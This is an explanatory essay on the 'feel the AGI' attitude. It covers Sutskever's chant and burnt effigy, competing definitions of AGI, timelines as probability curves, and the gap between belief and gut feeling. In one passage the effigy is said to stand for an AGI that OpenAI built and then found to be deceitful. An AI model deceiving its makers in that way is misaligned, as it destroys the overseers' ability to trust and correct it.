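# "Feel the AGI": the belief that artificial general intelligence is near, and its part in public debate

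## Where the phrase came from and what it refers to

"Feel the AGI" is a slogan from inside OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Outside the company, it has come to stand for the conviction that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is only a few years away and will change nearly everything. AGI usually means AI that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but people also use the term in several other senses, and much of the argument over whether AGI is near is about what the term means. "AGI-pilled" is related slang for someone who has come to take near-term AGI seriously and sees other matters in that light.

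Ilya Sutskever coined the slogan. He helped create AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that many people consider the start of the current AI boom, then co-founded OpenAI and led its work towards AGI as chief scientist. He left in 2024 to co-found Safe Superintelligence, a startup whose stated concern is keeping control of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at almost all cognitive tasks.

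### The chant and the effigy

Almost all the public evidence about the ritual comes from one reporter, Karen Hao. She and Charlie Warzel published "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI" in *The Atlantic* in November 2023, just after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees told them that Sutskever constantly repeated "feel the AGI" and led the staff in chanting it at the company's 2022 holiday party. The phrase was popular enough that employees made a Slack reaction emoji of it.

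The account of the effigy comes from the same article. Two people familiar with the event said that Sutskever commissioned a local artist to make a wooden figure for a leadership off-site, representing an "unaligned" AI (one whose behaviour departs from what its makers want), and that he set fire to it.

Hao told the story again in her book *Empire of AI* (2025). The article placed the off-site in 2023, a date Business Insider repeated, but the book places it in September 2022. The book is probably right, since Hao had more time and more sources by then. Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, report that the book's sources included about 90 current and former employees. The symbolism also differs slightly. In the book, the figure stands for an AGI that OpenAI had built and believed to be good but then found to be deceitful, and burning it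 represents a duty to destroy one's own work. The book doesn't independently confirm the article, though, because the article already drew on Hao's research for the book (Willison, 2023).

Earlier accounts describe one chant at a party and a phrase Sutskever used habitually. Later, *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* (Heaven, 2025) describes chants "at team meetings", and a Tech Policy Press article describes chants "around the office". Sutskever may well have done it in all these places, but neither article gives a source for the wider claim.

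Hao also reported that in the summer of 2023 Sutskever told colleagues, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," adding that entering it would be optional. He reasoned that governments everywhere would covet such a powerful technology and that the scientists who had built it would need protection. One researcher who heard the exchange described it to Hao, and two other sources confirmed to her that Sutskever often mentioned such a bunker. Al-Sibai's *OpenAI's Top Scientist Wanted to "Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI"* similarly changes the account, describing those two sources as present for the exchange. Neither OpenAI nor Sutskever responded when Hetzner and Ivanova asked for comment.

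None of this is a reason to doubt that the chant and the fire took place, but it is much harder to know how solemn they were. Burning a wooden figure is the central event of the Burning Man festival, which is popular in the Bay Area technology industry, and colleagues who knew the reference could have taken the effigy as a half-joke about a danger they did take seriously. One researcher told Hao that Sutskever belonged to a group who expected AGI to bring "literally a rapture", but that is a colleague's description of his beliefs. Sutskever himself told Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review, a few months before leaving OpenAI, that the technology would be "monumental" and that "there will be a before and an after".

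### From ritual to headline

Outsiders learned the phrase from the *Atlantic* article and mostly used it to tease. Commenters on technology forums wrote of people "feeling the AGI" as if describing a preacher's congregation, and Al-Sibai's bunker story ran under the mocking subheading "Feel The AGI".

At OpenAI the phrase was becoming a commercial slogan. In February 2025 Altman wrote on X that GPT-4.5, which the company was about to release, had been more of a "feel the AGI" moment for its testers than he had expected. He was using the phrase to describe a product's effect on its users, and it no longer had much to do with a party or a fire. A month later the technology columnist Kevin Roose applied it approvingly to himself in *The New York Times*.

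In October 2025 Heaven opened a long critical feature by asking readers whether they were feeling it, and used "feeling the AGI" as the name of an outlook they would already know. In 2026 some prominent people went further and declared that AGI was already here. Whether they are right depends heavily on how AGI is defined.

### How AGI got its name, and why nobody pinned it down

In about 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin about machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would annoy people because narrow AI is real too. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". In a 2013 MIRI interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, Goertzel recalled thinking that the name lacked pizazz but was the best suggestion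 he had. He later learned that Mark Gubrud had used the same words in a 1997 article on future technologies, so Goertzel claims only to have spread the term.

The futurist Ray Kurzweil favoured an existing alternative to "AGI", "strong AI". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel gives two reasons for avoiding it. Its opposite, "weak AI", is an insulting label for something like the chess computer Deep Blue, and philosophers had already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. "AGI" had the advantage of echoing the "g factor", the general ability that psychologists think IQ tests measure. Goertzel also acknowledged that the term has defects, since no real intelligence is ever completely general and nobody has a totally clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

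Legg didn't define AGI when he named it. He told MIT Technology Review that he hadn't thought a definition necessary, because he had in mind a field of study more than an artifact. A field of study can be useful to researchers without a precise definition, and it has no arrival date. Once people began to ask when AGI would come, they were treating it as an artifact, and the lack of a precise definition became a serious problem.

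The term, which an editor had wanted for a book cover, spread anyway. Goertzel helped set up an annual AGI conference in 2008, often held at the same time as the big academic AI meetings, and he credits it with keeping the term alive when the book alone might not have. Legg brought the term to DeepMind, which he co-founded in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. He remembers "an astonishing amount of eye-rolling" at conferences in those days. The investor Peter Thiel, whom Goertzel had spent a day trying to interest in AGI, became an early backer of DeepMind (now part of Google) and later of OpenAI, which made AGI its stated purpose. AGI became the declared goal of some of the richest companies in the world.

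### Three definitions

By late 2025, definitions of AGI were "all over the map", as *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025) put it, ranging from human-level ability to a new form of superhuman life. Serious discussion mostly uses three of them. The third defines a related term, transformative AI, which many forecasters prefer because it avoids the word "intelligence".

| Definition | A system qualifies if | What would settle the matter |
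|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | it is highly autonomous and outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | comparison with paid workers, occupation by occupation |
| Google DeepMind's levels (2023) | it reaches a stated level of skill across most cognitive tasks | a broad set of tests with human scores alongside |
| Transformative AI (Open Philanthropy, 2016) | it changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did | economic and social history, mostly after the fact |

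The charter defines AGI by the work it can do, but leaves open which work counts. The bar is far lower if "economically valuable work" means work at a computer than if it includes plumbing and nursing, which would require a very good robot body. OpenAI has also used a much cruder test. According to Tech Policy Press, a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. That is easy to check, but profit depends as much on the market as on what the system can do.

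In 2023, some twenty years after leaving the problem open, Legg and other Google DeepMind researchers proposed a scheme that separates how broad a system's abilities are from how good it is at each of them. Performance runs from "Emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better) through "Competent" (at least the median skilled adult), "Expert" (the 90th percentile) and "Virtuoso" (the 99th) to "Superhuman". A chess program, for example, is superhuman but narrow. The researchers rated the 2023 version of ChatGPT an emerging AGI. They suggested that most earlier writers had used "AGI" to mean the competent level, which no public system had then reached. Because the scheme has no single threshold, anyone who uses it has to say which level they mean.

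Transformative AI is defined by its consequences. Holden Karnofsky of the foundation Open Philanthropy introduced the term for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A fairly narrow system could qualify if, for instance, it greatly sped up scientific research and did nothing else. It could also take years for a system that matched humans at everything to qualify, if firms were slow to adopt it or governments restricted its use.

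### One system, several answers

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, is a convenient test case because the company and outside evaluators have published many results for it. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compares those results with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence, and starts from the observation that none of those tests is generally accepted.

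Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, two of the agent tests whose results OpenAI reports. It therefore seems some way short of the charter's standard for AGI, which is outperforming humans at most paid work. The scores could understate how close Astra is, because human workers don't get 100% on such tests either, or overstate it, because passing a test task is not the same as holding down a job. A reader of the charter would reasonably say that AGI is not here but might be near.

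Astra is clearly an emerging AGI on DeepMind's scale, so anyone who counts the lowest level as AGI will say that it arrived in 2023 and that calling it near is out of date. Whether Astra is a competent AGI is a better question, but nobody can answer it properly yet. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems far beyond the median skilled adult. But the competent level requires comparing it with skilled adults across *most* cognitive tasks, and AGI Society found that evaluators had not tested Astra directly on several of the proposed dimensions of intelligence.

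To judge whether Astra is transformative AI, one would have to look at economic output, employment and the pace of discovery some years from now. No score measures these directly, so a person could accept every published result for Astra and still think transformative AI is decades away.

There are other definitions besides these three. The common informal one is a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Tree of Woe, in *Well, That Happened Fast*, quotes at some length a comment in *Nature* from early 2026 whose writers conclude that existing systems meet this definition. In March, months before Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said "I think it's now" when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about AGI, but Fridman had defined it as a system able to start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang pointed out that Fridman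 hadn't said the company had to last. In the same interview, he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero percent, as Jacobs (2026) reports in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*.

Two people can therefore disagree about whether AGI is near while agreeing about everything a given system can do. They can also both predict "AGI by 2030" and expect quite different worlds.

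### What a timeline is

In this debate a "timeline" is a person's estimate of when AGI, or some other stated milestone, will arrive. Often it is just a year or a span of years. Fortune (2023), for example, reported Sutskever's belief that superintelligence, which he distinguished from AGI, could arrive within ten years. But "could" is consistent with a probability of 5% or 95%, which warrant very different behaviour.

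Stating a timeline as a probability distribution removes the ambiguity. For each year *t*, *F(t)* is the probability a person gives to the milestone having arrived by the end of that year. The timeline is the whole curve *F*, and the median is the year in which it crosses one half. People who speak of "short timelines" generally mean at least even odds of AGI within about five years.

Suppose that in late 2026 two forecasters both answer "2031" (the numbers are invented).

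| | by 2027 | by 2031 | by 2033 | by 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10% | 50% | 55% | 75% |
| Ben | under 1% | 50% | 95% | nearly 100% |

Anna and Ben have the same median date for AGI, and both have short timelines. Ben is nearly sure that AGI will come within a narrow range of dates. Anna thinks there is a one in ten chance that it will come by the end of next year, which is enough to worry someone responsible for a country's emergency planning. She also thinks there is a one in four chance that it will come after 2045 or never.

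Suppose 2033 ends without AGI. Ben gave that outcome a 5% chance, so he has been badly surprised and should doubt whatever model he was using. Anna gave it 45% and has little to explain. Under her forecast, the chance of AGI by 2045, given that it hasn't come by 2033, is (0.75 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or about 44%. If they had both published only the year 2031, an onlooker would have to mark both forecasts as wrong.

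A single year is also ambiguous because it may be the median or the *mode*, the year more likely than any other. Most AGI timelines have a long tail into the future, so the mode normally falls earlier than the median, sometimes by several years. A person who names their most likely year can therefore sound more confident of early arrival than they are.

A probability curve is only as clear as the milestone attached to it. On DeepMind's scale, an expert AGI is also a competent one, so the probability of reaching expert AGI by any given year can't exceed the probability of reaching competent AGI by then. A forecaster who switches from one to the other without saying so will seem to have changed their expectations when they have only changed the milestone. Comparing one person's date for AGI with another's date for superintelligence creates the same confusion.

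### What systems could do in late 2026

The abilities people were reacting to in late 2026 were formidable but uneven. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments in which the system gets no instructions in words and has to work out the goal by exploring. According to AGI Society, Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize cautioned against treating even a perfect score as proof of AGI. Astra's results on other tests were more middling, with 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which involves operating a computer, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which involves working from a command line. OpenAI also announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and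 smoothness problem, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. An unreleased internal model produced the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and check it. As of September, the proof had not yet been independently reviewed.

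## Belief, feeling and group membership: what the attitude consists of

Someone who "feels the AGI" may think AGI is very likely to arrive within a few years, have a vivid sense that it is close, or just belong to a circle of people who talk about it all the time. A person who fits one of these descriptions often fits the others, but not always. Arguments about the attitude tend to go wrong when an observer sees one part of it and assumes the rest.

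The belief is an expectation that AGI will arrive soon, held on reflection and under a definition of AGI that the person can state. The feeling is a gut-level sense that AGI is really coming, which can take the form of awe, dread or urgency and involves no numerical estimate. Membership is social, in that members use the group's vocabulary, understand its references and recognise one another.

It is easy to imagine someone with only the belief, the feeling or the group membership, and some real people come close. A civil servant might read some forecasts and settle on a 60% chance of AGI by 2031, but feel nothing in particular and know nobody in the AI industry. A tourist on her first ride in a driverless car might feel sure for ten minutes that the future has arrived, then over dinner put the chance of AGI by 2031 at 5%. A new recruit at an AI company might pick up the slang in a week and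 never think about when AGI could arrive.

### A convinced head and an unconvinced gut

*Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for Open Philanthropy, describes believing something without feeling it. The essay is about the chance that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe rather than when AGI will arrive, but the gap between belief and feeling is the same. Carlsmith laughed when he first heard about the danger in 2013. Later he read the arguments and thought them strong enough to take seriously, yet the danger still felt abstract. He pictured charred cities when he thought about nuclear war, but for AI he got only as far as nano-bots, which he wasn't good at imagining. When he asked someone at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, how to picture an AI killing everyone, the person suggested "whirling knives".

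Many of the people he met in the field were in the same state. Then a new generation of language models came out, and he felt visceral alarm. This puzzled him, because he had expected the models to improve fast and they had.

The theologian John Henry Newman described a similar difference in *The Grammar of Assent* (1870). He distinguished notional assent, in which a person accepts a proposition as an abstraction, from real assent, in which they accept it as something concrete. The philosopher H. H. Price illustrates this with a train journey in his lecture *Newman's Distinction between Real and Notional Assent*. Everyone knows that the United States is a very large country, but someone who spends three and a half days crossing it by rail comes to know this in a new way. Newman took "real" from the Latin *res*, "thing", and does not use it to mean "true". A child can give real assent to a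 false proposition, such as that the bogeyman in the shoe cupboard has black eyes. So if someone's belief in AGI suddenly becomes vivid, that is no reason to think it true.

Newman also held that inference is always notional. If he was right, a person who accepts near-term AGI because the trends point that way won't come to feel it just by going over the argument again. He separated apprehending a proposition from assenting to it, so someone can picture AGI vividly while doubting that it will come. His scheme fits forecasts poorly in one respect, because he denied that assent has degrees, and AGI timelines are expressed in degrees of confidence. Price thought he was wrong to deny this. Newman's distinction between notional and real still holds if assent has degrees, because a person can contemplate a 20% chance either abstractly or vividly.

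For Newman, feeling the AGI would be another way of holding the same belief. On the philosopher Tamar Gendler's account, a gut feeling can contradict a belief. Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, begins with the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends 70 feet past the rim, some 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. Visitors who step onto it believe that it will hold, or they would stay off, but some are terrified anyway. Gendler says that they *alieve* something different from what they believe. An alief is a bundle of associated images, feelings and impulses set off by a person's surroundings or thoughts, in this case with content like "Not a safe place to be!" It differs from doubt, because the visitors don't think they are gambling and would bet that the glass will hold. They also haven't forgotten that the glass is solid or deceived themselves about it.

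Some philosophers think "alief" is only a new label for several familiar states, but the Skywalk is a useful comparison even if they are right. Carlsmith's case is the Skywalk in reverse, with an alarming belief and a calm alief. A street that looks as it did ten years ago will trigger the usual expectations in someone walking down it, whatever they think about 2031. If so, the feeling should come and go with a person's surroundings, and people can arrange their surroundings to bring it on. Gendler gives the example of setting her watch five minutes fast, which makes her hurry even though she knows it is fast. A chant at an office party could likewise bring on the feeling in people who already hold the belief, whether or not anyone at OpenAI thought of it that way.

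Carlsmith used to treat his gut's calm as a sign that the arguments might be wrong. He now gives it less weight, because gut feelings are unreliable about things that haven't happened yet. A young man going to war may sincerely say that he expects to see friends die, and still be quite unprepared for it. Carlsmith still has some respect for gut feelings. He thinks that people who don't feel or act as though they believe something should ask why, and that those who tell others to ignore their guts are sometimes trying to get past useful defences.

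A gut feeling that comes from excitement can be just as wrong. In April 2023 Carlsmith opened a research paper about 25 artificial agents that lived in a small simulated town and held a Valentine's Day party. He felt himself move towards the view that he was living in a simulation too. But he would already have given very high odds to seeing something like this one day (a friend had said as much to him months before), so he had learned almost nothing from the paper.

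### How far a person can expect to change their mind

Probability theory has an exact rule about such cases, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and rationality, called *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. Before a person looks at some evidence, they can list the probabilities they might hold afterwards and weight each by how likely they are to end up there. The weighted average must equal the probability they hold now. For a hypothesis *H* and a piece of evidence *E* that may or may not turn up:

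P(*H*) = P(*E*) × P(*H* given *E*) + P(not *E*) × P(*H* given not *E*)

Suppose Clara gives AGI by 2032 a 20% chance. She says she will go up to 60% if an AI system passes a certain test next year, and she thinks a pass is 25% likely. To be consistent, her 20% must equal the average of her estimates after a pass and after a fail, weighted by how likely each is. A pass contributes 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15, so a fail, which is 75% likely, must contribute the other 0.05. Her estimate after a fail must therefore be 0.05 / 0.75, or about 7%, though it's easy to announce the rise to 60% without having thought about this drop.

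Now suppose she thinks a pass is 50% likely. The pass alone contributes 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.30, which is already more than her 20%. A fail would have to take her to minus 20%, which is impossible.

| Chance Clara gives to a pass | Where a fail must leave her |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 16% |
| 25% | about 7% |
| one in three | 0% |
| 50% | −20%, which is impossible |

If Clara thinks a pass is as likely as not, her numbers are inconsistent and she has to change one. She might decide that the test is weaker evidence than she thought, or that a pass is less likely. But if she is confident of both estimates, she should give AGI by 2032 at least a 30% chance now, before she knows the result.

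Carlsmith points out that the rule allows people to predict which way their mind will change, though it is sometimes taken to forbid this. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should expect to become surer. The small chance of a large fall in confidence balances the very likely small rise. In the same way, a person can expect each new model to make AGI seem a little closer, provided that a disappointing one would make it seem much further away.

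However, nobody should think there is more than a one in two chance that their probability will ever double, or more than a one in ten chance that it will grow tenfold. If they did, those cases alone would push the average of their possible future probabilities above their current one.

Take a sceptic who gives AGI by 2032 a 2% chance. She can allow at most a one in five chance that her estimate will ever reach 10%. If a certain demonstration would raise it to 10%, and she thinks current trends will probably produce that demonstration by next summer, her estimate should already be above 2%. The same rule applies to a believer who is 98% sure. He gives 2% to AGI not arriving by 2032, so he can allow at most a one in fifteen chance that his confidence will ever fall to 70%. If he thinks two slow years would lower it that far, and that two slow years are quite possible, 98% is too high.

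Carlsmith noticed an inconsistency of this kind in his own thinking. In a 2021 report, he estimated a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that people would develop the relevant kind of advanced AI by then. These figures imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI is developed. When he imagined facing such machines, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% chance would warrant, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

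Carlsmith also shows how the mistake could cost money. Suppose someone is 80% sure that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". Before encountering it, they put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, or 18% overall. They agree that if GPT-6 does turn out scary smart, they will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, since they expect the ticket to be worth only $20 to them. Then they encounter the model, and their gut reaction raises the 20% to 50%. They now have to sell for $30 a ticket they value at $50. He leaves aside how anyone would collect the payout after a catastrophe. If they had foreseen the 50%, their overall figure would have been 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%, from the start.

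This only works if the later fear deserves trust. A person with a flying phobia knows that their estimate of the chance of a crash will shoot up once they board, but they shouldn't raise it in advance. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self, who will have seen more, but he calls this a judgement call. The rule also doesn't justify defending an old estimate. People who discover that last year's number was silly should say "oops" and change it.

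By the same rule, estimates shouldn't follow a person's moods. One reader of Carlsmith's essay considered someone whose estimate swings between 20% and 30%. If they reason consistently, then at 20% they can see at most a two in three chance of reaching 30%, and at 30% at most a seven in eight chance of going back. They should therefore put the chance of making the round trip ten times at less than half a percent. Anyone whose timeline shortens at every product launch and lengthens again within the month is probably reporting their excitement. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, suggested a kinder explanation to Carlsmith, which is that people can hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, and different parts stand out on different days.

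### Talking like a member

Jasmine Sun, a writer in San Francisco, spent her first two years there trying to ignore talk of this kind. Then so many people she knew "started converting" that she decided to study it and began asking friends to introduce her to the "most AGI-pilled person you know". In her essay *agi (disambiguation)* she concludes that AGI is less a technical milestone than an aspiration and "a shibboleth", a word that shows which group its speaker belongs to. She also calls it a Schelling point, something people converge on without having agreed to, as two friends separated in a strange city might both go to the main station.

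Part of her evidence is how little some people cared what the word meant. One friend told her that they would know AGI when they saw it. An AI engineer said that asking him to define it was like asking when aliens will land. People who share a word and don't mind what it refers to may well be using it to recognise one another. But they may also not mind because they expect AI to pass every plausible threshold within a short time, which gives them little reason to care which one is called AGI. A good way to tell which explanation fits someone is to ask what would count as AGI *not* having arrived by 2031, since a person with a real forecast should be able to answer.

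Sun combines belief, feeling and membership when she describes the AGI-pilled. She says they expect machines to surpass humans soon, but what matters to them is "a feeling of existential weight" rather than any particular milestone. Her own case shows that a person can easily have some of these without the others. She feels a small surge of awe whenever ChatGPT identifies a bird from a photo, and she plans to keep saying "building AGI" because it's a handy shorthand, but she wouldn't yet call herself a believer.

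She traces the vocabulary, timelines and risk scenarios that dominate policy discussion to about 50 people, most of them in the Bay Area, from overlapping circles of transhumanists, rationalists and effective altruists. If she is right about the common origin, the group's agreement is weaker evidence for its views. Ten people who say "2030" after reading the same blog posts provide much less evidence than ten who worked it out separately, though 2030 could still be correct.

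The "pill" in "AGI-pilled" comes from the film *The Matrix*, whose hero swallows a red pill and sees the world as it really is. The slang therefore implies that anyone who hasn't taken the pill is missing something. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, deliberately uses it that way in *The Three AI Pills* (2026). In his scheme, AI-pilled people take seriously what AI can already do. AGI-pilled people accept that it will be able to do a lot more. ASI-pilled people (for artificial superintelligence) expect it to do approximately everything better than they can, within their natural lifetimes. Mowshowitz, who is ASI-pilled himself, thinks stopping at the AGI pill is wrong but reasonable, and stopping any earlier is unreasonable.

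None of this implies a short timeline, and a person could take Mowshowitz's second pill, or even his third, and think that AGI is thirty years away. AI could do a lot more than it can today and still fall well short of doing almost everything a human can, and one reader asked Mowshowitz why he called that AGI at all. For a young reader, "within our natural lifetimes" could mean fifty years from now. Another reader, who gave AGI an 80–90% chance of arriving by 2032–2035, wrote that being ASI-pilled shouldn't commit anybody to particular dates.

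The main difference between the last two pills is how much a person thinks greater intelligence will matter. Those who stop at AGI expect daily life to go on much as before, in the way that life in 2026 resembles life in 1926. They point to bottlenecks such as the supply of chips and the time physical work takes, or they think extra intelligence stops helping at some point. Mowshowitz calls this last idea "Intelligence Denialism". He replies that a mind with every human skill, working much faster and in many copies, would outdo anyone even if it never had a thought that a human couldn't have.

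Mowshowitz's pills also mark a social boundary. He advises his readers to point out when a position depends on not being AGI-pilled, and to "engage or not engage" accordingly. That will save time when the position rests on ignorance of what current systems do. But it also gives believers an excuse to ignore someone who has an outdated picture of AI but may still have a good point about, say, electricity supply. Mowshowitz asks those who stop at the second pill to write down the least impressive thing they think AI will never do, and which near-term observations would change their minds, and believers could usefully answer the same questions.

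### Optimism, fear, acceleration and selling

*Optimism* about AI is the expectation that it will do more good than harm. Mowshowitz thinks that if AI stopped improving today, it would still have as large an effect as the internet, mostly for the better. He is much more worried about the effects of further improvement. He and many people like him are less optimistic about AI because they expect it to become more capable.

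People can fear AI without expecting AGI. Sun lists security breaches, misinformation, job loss and discrimination among the harms already happening. Conversely, Carlsmith describes a coherent view on which AGI will probably arrive by 2070 and will probably be fine. People who hold this view should still expect to become more worried for a while. He borrows an example from Grace, in which a boater is 80% sure there is a waterfall ahead and thinks one waterfall in ten would be big enough to kill her. Her risk of death is now 8%. If she passes the place where a sign would rule out a waterfall and sees none, the risk rises to 10%, though the waterfall will most likely turn out to be small.

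*Accelerationism* is the view that people should develop AI faster. A belief about when AGI will arrive doesn't imply this view without a further opinion about what AGI would bring. Some ASI-pilled people want an international pause, partly because they think superintelligence may come soon. Someone else might want to speed up because AGI seems far off.

*Salesmanship* concerns what people say, whether or not they believe it. Sun suggests that a startup could declare AGI to help it recruit staff and raise money, though this would also invite scrutiny, and a backlash if the product disappointed. Commercial incentives can also favour modest claims. Altman has said in various ways that life won't change much after the singularity, the point at which AI progress is supposed to become explosive. Mowshowitz thinks that Altman knows better and is reassuring his audience. Mowshowitz is guessing at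 Altman's private opinion, but executives have reasons both to exaggerate to investors and to soothe the public, so neither kind of statement is good evidence of what they believe.

### Hard cases

Sun wonders why so many of the technical leaders of AI are also the people most concerned about its safety. A person can consistently expect AGI soon, dread it, belong to the group and work on building it, if they also accept the premise that AGI will come whether or not they take part and will go better if they do. Such people can look like hypocrites, or like they are advertising how powerful their product is, and some may be. Sun says that many researchers think of the project as raising a genius alien child, whose parents have a duty to do it well. This comparison assumes that the child is coming. A colleague who expects AGI just as soon but rejects the premise has good reason to resign, so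 a builder's sincere belief that AGI is near does little to show that they should be building it.

Some people use AI every day and still expect slow change. Sun is close to this view. She thinks some company will one day announce AGI, everyone will argue about it online, and the world will look much the same as it did the day before. By Mowshowitz's test, she has taken the first pill and probably the second, since she expects systems to grow more powerful and more autonomous. People like this may agree with the believers about what AI will be able to do but expect people to adopt it more slowly, because even electricity took decades to spread. They can therefore have a short timeline for AGI and a long one for transformative AI.

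The hardest case is someone who states a short timeline but plans for an ordinary future. Suppose a man says there is a 60% chance of AGI by 2031, and pays into a pension that he can't touch until 2055. The pension is sensible even if he means what he says, which his friends deny. His own estimate leaves a 40% chance of no AGI by 2031, and he may well need the money even if it does come.

Suppose someone says there is a 95% chance that AGI is near, adds that it will do all the work of lawyers, and then begins seven years of training to become one. Perhaps he is only talking the way his friends talk. Or his assent may be notional, so that the 95% plays no part in how he chooses a career. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel would be reluctant to say either that he believes it or that he doesn't. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel 2008) argues that a sincere judgement made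 in the moment can differ from belief, which depends on how someone is generally disposed to act and react. When those dispositions are mixed, neither description is quite right. A later version of the paper gives the example of a man who learns by email that a bridge on his route is closed and realises at once that he must go another way, but drives towards the bridge on each of the next two days. Neither dishonesty nor a wish to impress a group explains his behaviour.

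One can tell these explanations apart by the marks of belief that Gendler relies on: what a person endorses when asked directly, what they would bet on, what else they conclude from it, and how they behave overall. If the trainee lawyer will bet at his stated odds and has changed his other plans, he is like the visitor on the Skywalk, and the law course is a lapse. If he won't bet and has drawn no other conclusions from the 95% figure, it is mostly a way of talking. But a man who expects money to matter much less after AGI has little reason to accept a bet that pays him only when AGI arrives. A fairer bet would pay him now and have him pay back more in 2032 if AGI hasn't come.

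## The argument from using the systems

Believers often argue that anyone who tries the latest model will see that AGI is near. This argument has more steps than it appears to.

1. In use, the latest systems do things that seem to need general intelligence.
2. The people using them can judge this for themselves.
3. What they see now is a guide to what is coming.

If all of this is true, a few afternoons with a good model should be enough to make a person expect AGI sooner. But being impressed by today's models is only part of a reason to expect it soon, because someone could rightly find them astonishing and still expect progress to stall.

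### What people report seeing

The best-known early example is *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a March 2023 paper by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research, who had access to GPT-4 before OpenAI released it. They thought standard tests were a poor guide because the answers might have been in the model's training data, so they wrote their own problems and asked follow-up questions, much as a psychologist might. They asked for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. When they asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, GPT-4 suggested arranging the eggs in a three-by-three grid on the book and resting the laptop on them. They also asked it to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams from text, and the result was crude but recognisable. To check that the model hadn't just memorised a drawing, they deleted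 the horn from the code and asked GPT-4 to add it back, which it did in the right place on the head.

Microsoft's paper "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be seen as an early, incomplete version of AGI. It also reported arithmetic errors and trouble with tasks that need planning ahead, and acknowledged that its method was informal and subjective. Inventing new problems made it less likely that GPT-4 had memorised the answers, but outsiders didn't know what it had been trained on and couldn't repeat the tests on the same version. Microsoft had also invested heavily in OpenAI, which developed GPT-4. The examples are still good evidence that GPT-4 could combine things it had probably never seen together, but much weaker evidence of how reliably it could do so.

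Two years later the economist Tyler Cowen made the argument with almost no examples. On 16 April 2025, the day OpenAI released its model o3, he wrote in his blog post, Marginal Revolution's *o3 and AGI, is April 16th AGI day?* (2025), that he thought it was AGI, "seriously". He told readers to ask it lots of questions and then ask themselves how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. He dismissed benchmarks and suggested that AGI, like pornography, might be something he knew when he saw it. In a second post, which New Savanna's *AGI, really?* (2025) quotes, he wrote that o3 "wipes the floor with the humans" on a vast array of topics, though people could trick it with questions that humans find quite simple.

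Cowen's question is a good one to put to anybody who raises the standard for AGI each time a model meets it. But asking a chatbot questions mostly tests how well it answers questions, which is what chatbots do best. Most definitions also require an AGI to carry a piece of work through to the end. Cowen himself didn't expect much to happen soon. He thought people would take a long time to learn to use the technology properly, and that securities prices wouldn't move significantly.

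Accounts of coding agents are better evidence, because they concern finished work. A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read and edit files, run programs, and retry after errors. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, wrote in January that the models of late 2025 were only incrementally better but had crossed "an invisible capability line", so that they could suddenly handle a whole group of much harder coding problems. By May he was calling this the November 2025 inflection point. Willison's *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026) also includes his own version of the unicorn test, which asks a model to write code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle.

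Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, quotes Adam Tornhill, who stopped writing code by hand in late 2025 after almost four decades of programming and has since released plenty of software by directing agents. Fowler thinks the Christmas break helped people make this change, because it gave those who had been too busy to experiment a couple of free weeks. Accounts by former sceptics are more persuasive still. Willison (2026) recommends one by Max Woolf, who had doubted that coding agents were much use. Woolf started with simple programs for collecting YouTube data and eventually took on porting scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library, to another programming language.

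Experienced people don't change how they work for a novelty, so these accounts show that the agents were doing something valuable, though it is harder to know how valuable. In November 2026 Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, passed on an estimate from Eli Tyre, who had spent 70 hours at the screen over two months building software with an AI subscription. The estimate was that the same work would once have taken at least 7,000 hours, a hundred times as long, and cost $500,000. But it came from Fable, an AI model made by Anthropic, whose Claude models Tyre had been using.

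### How well users can judge

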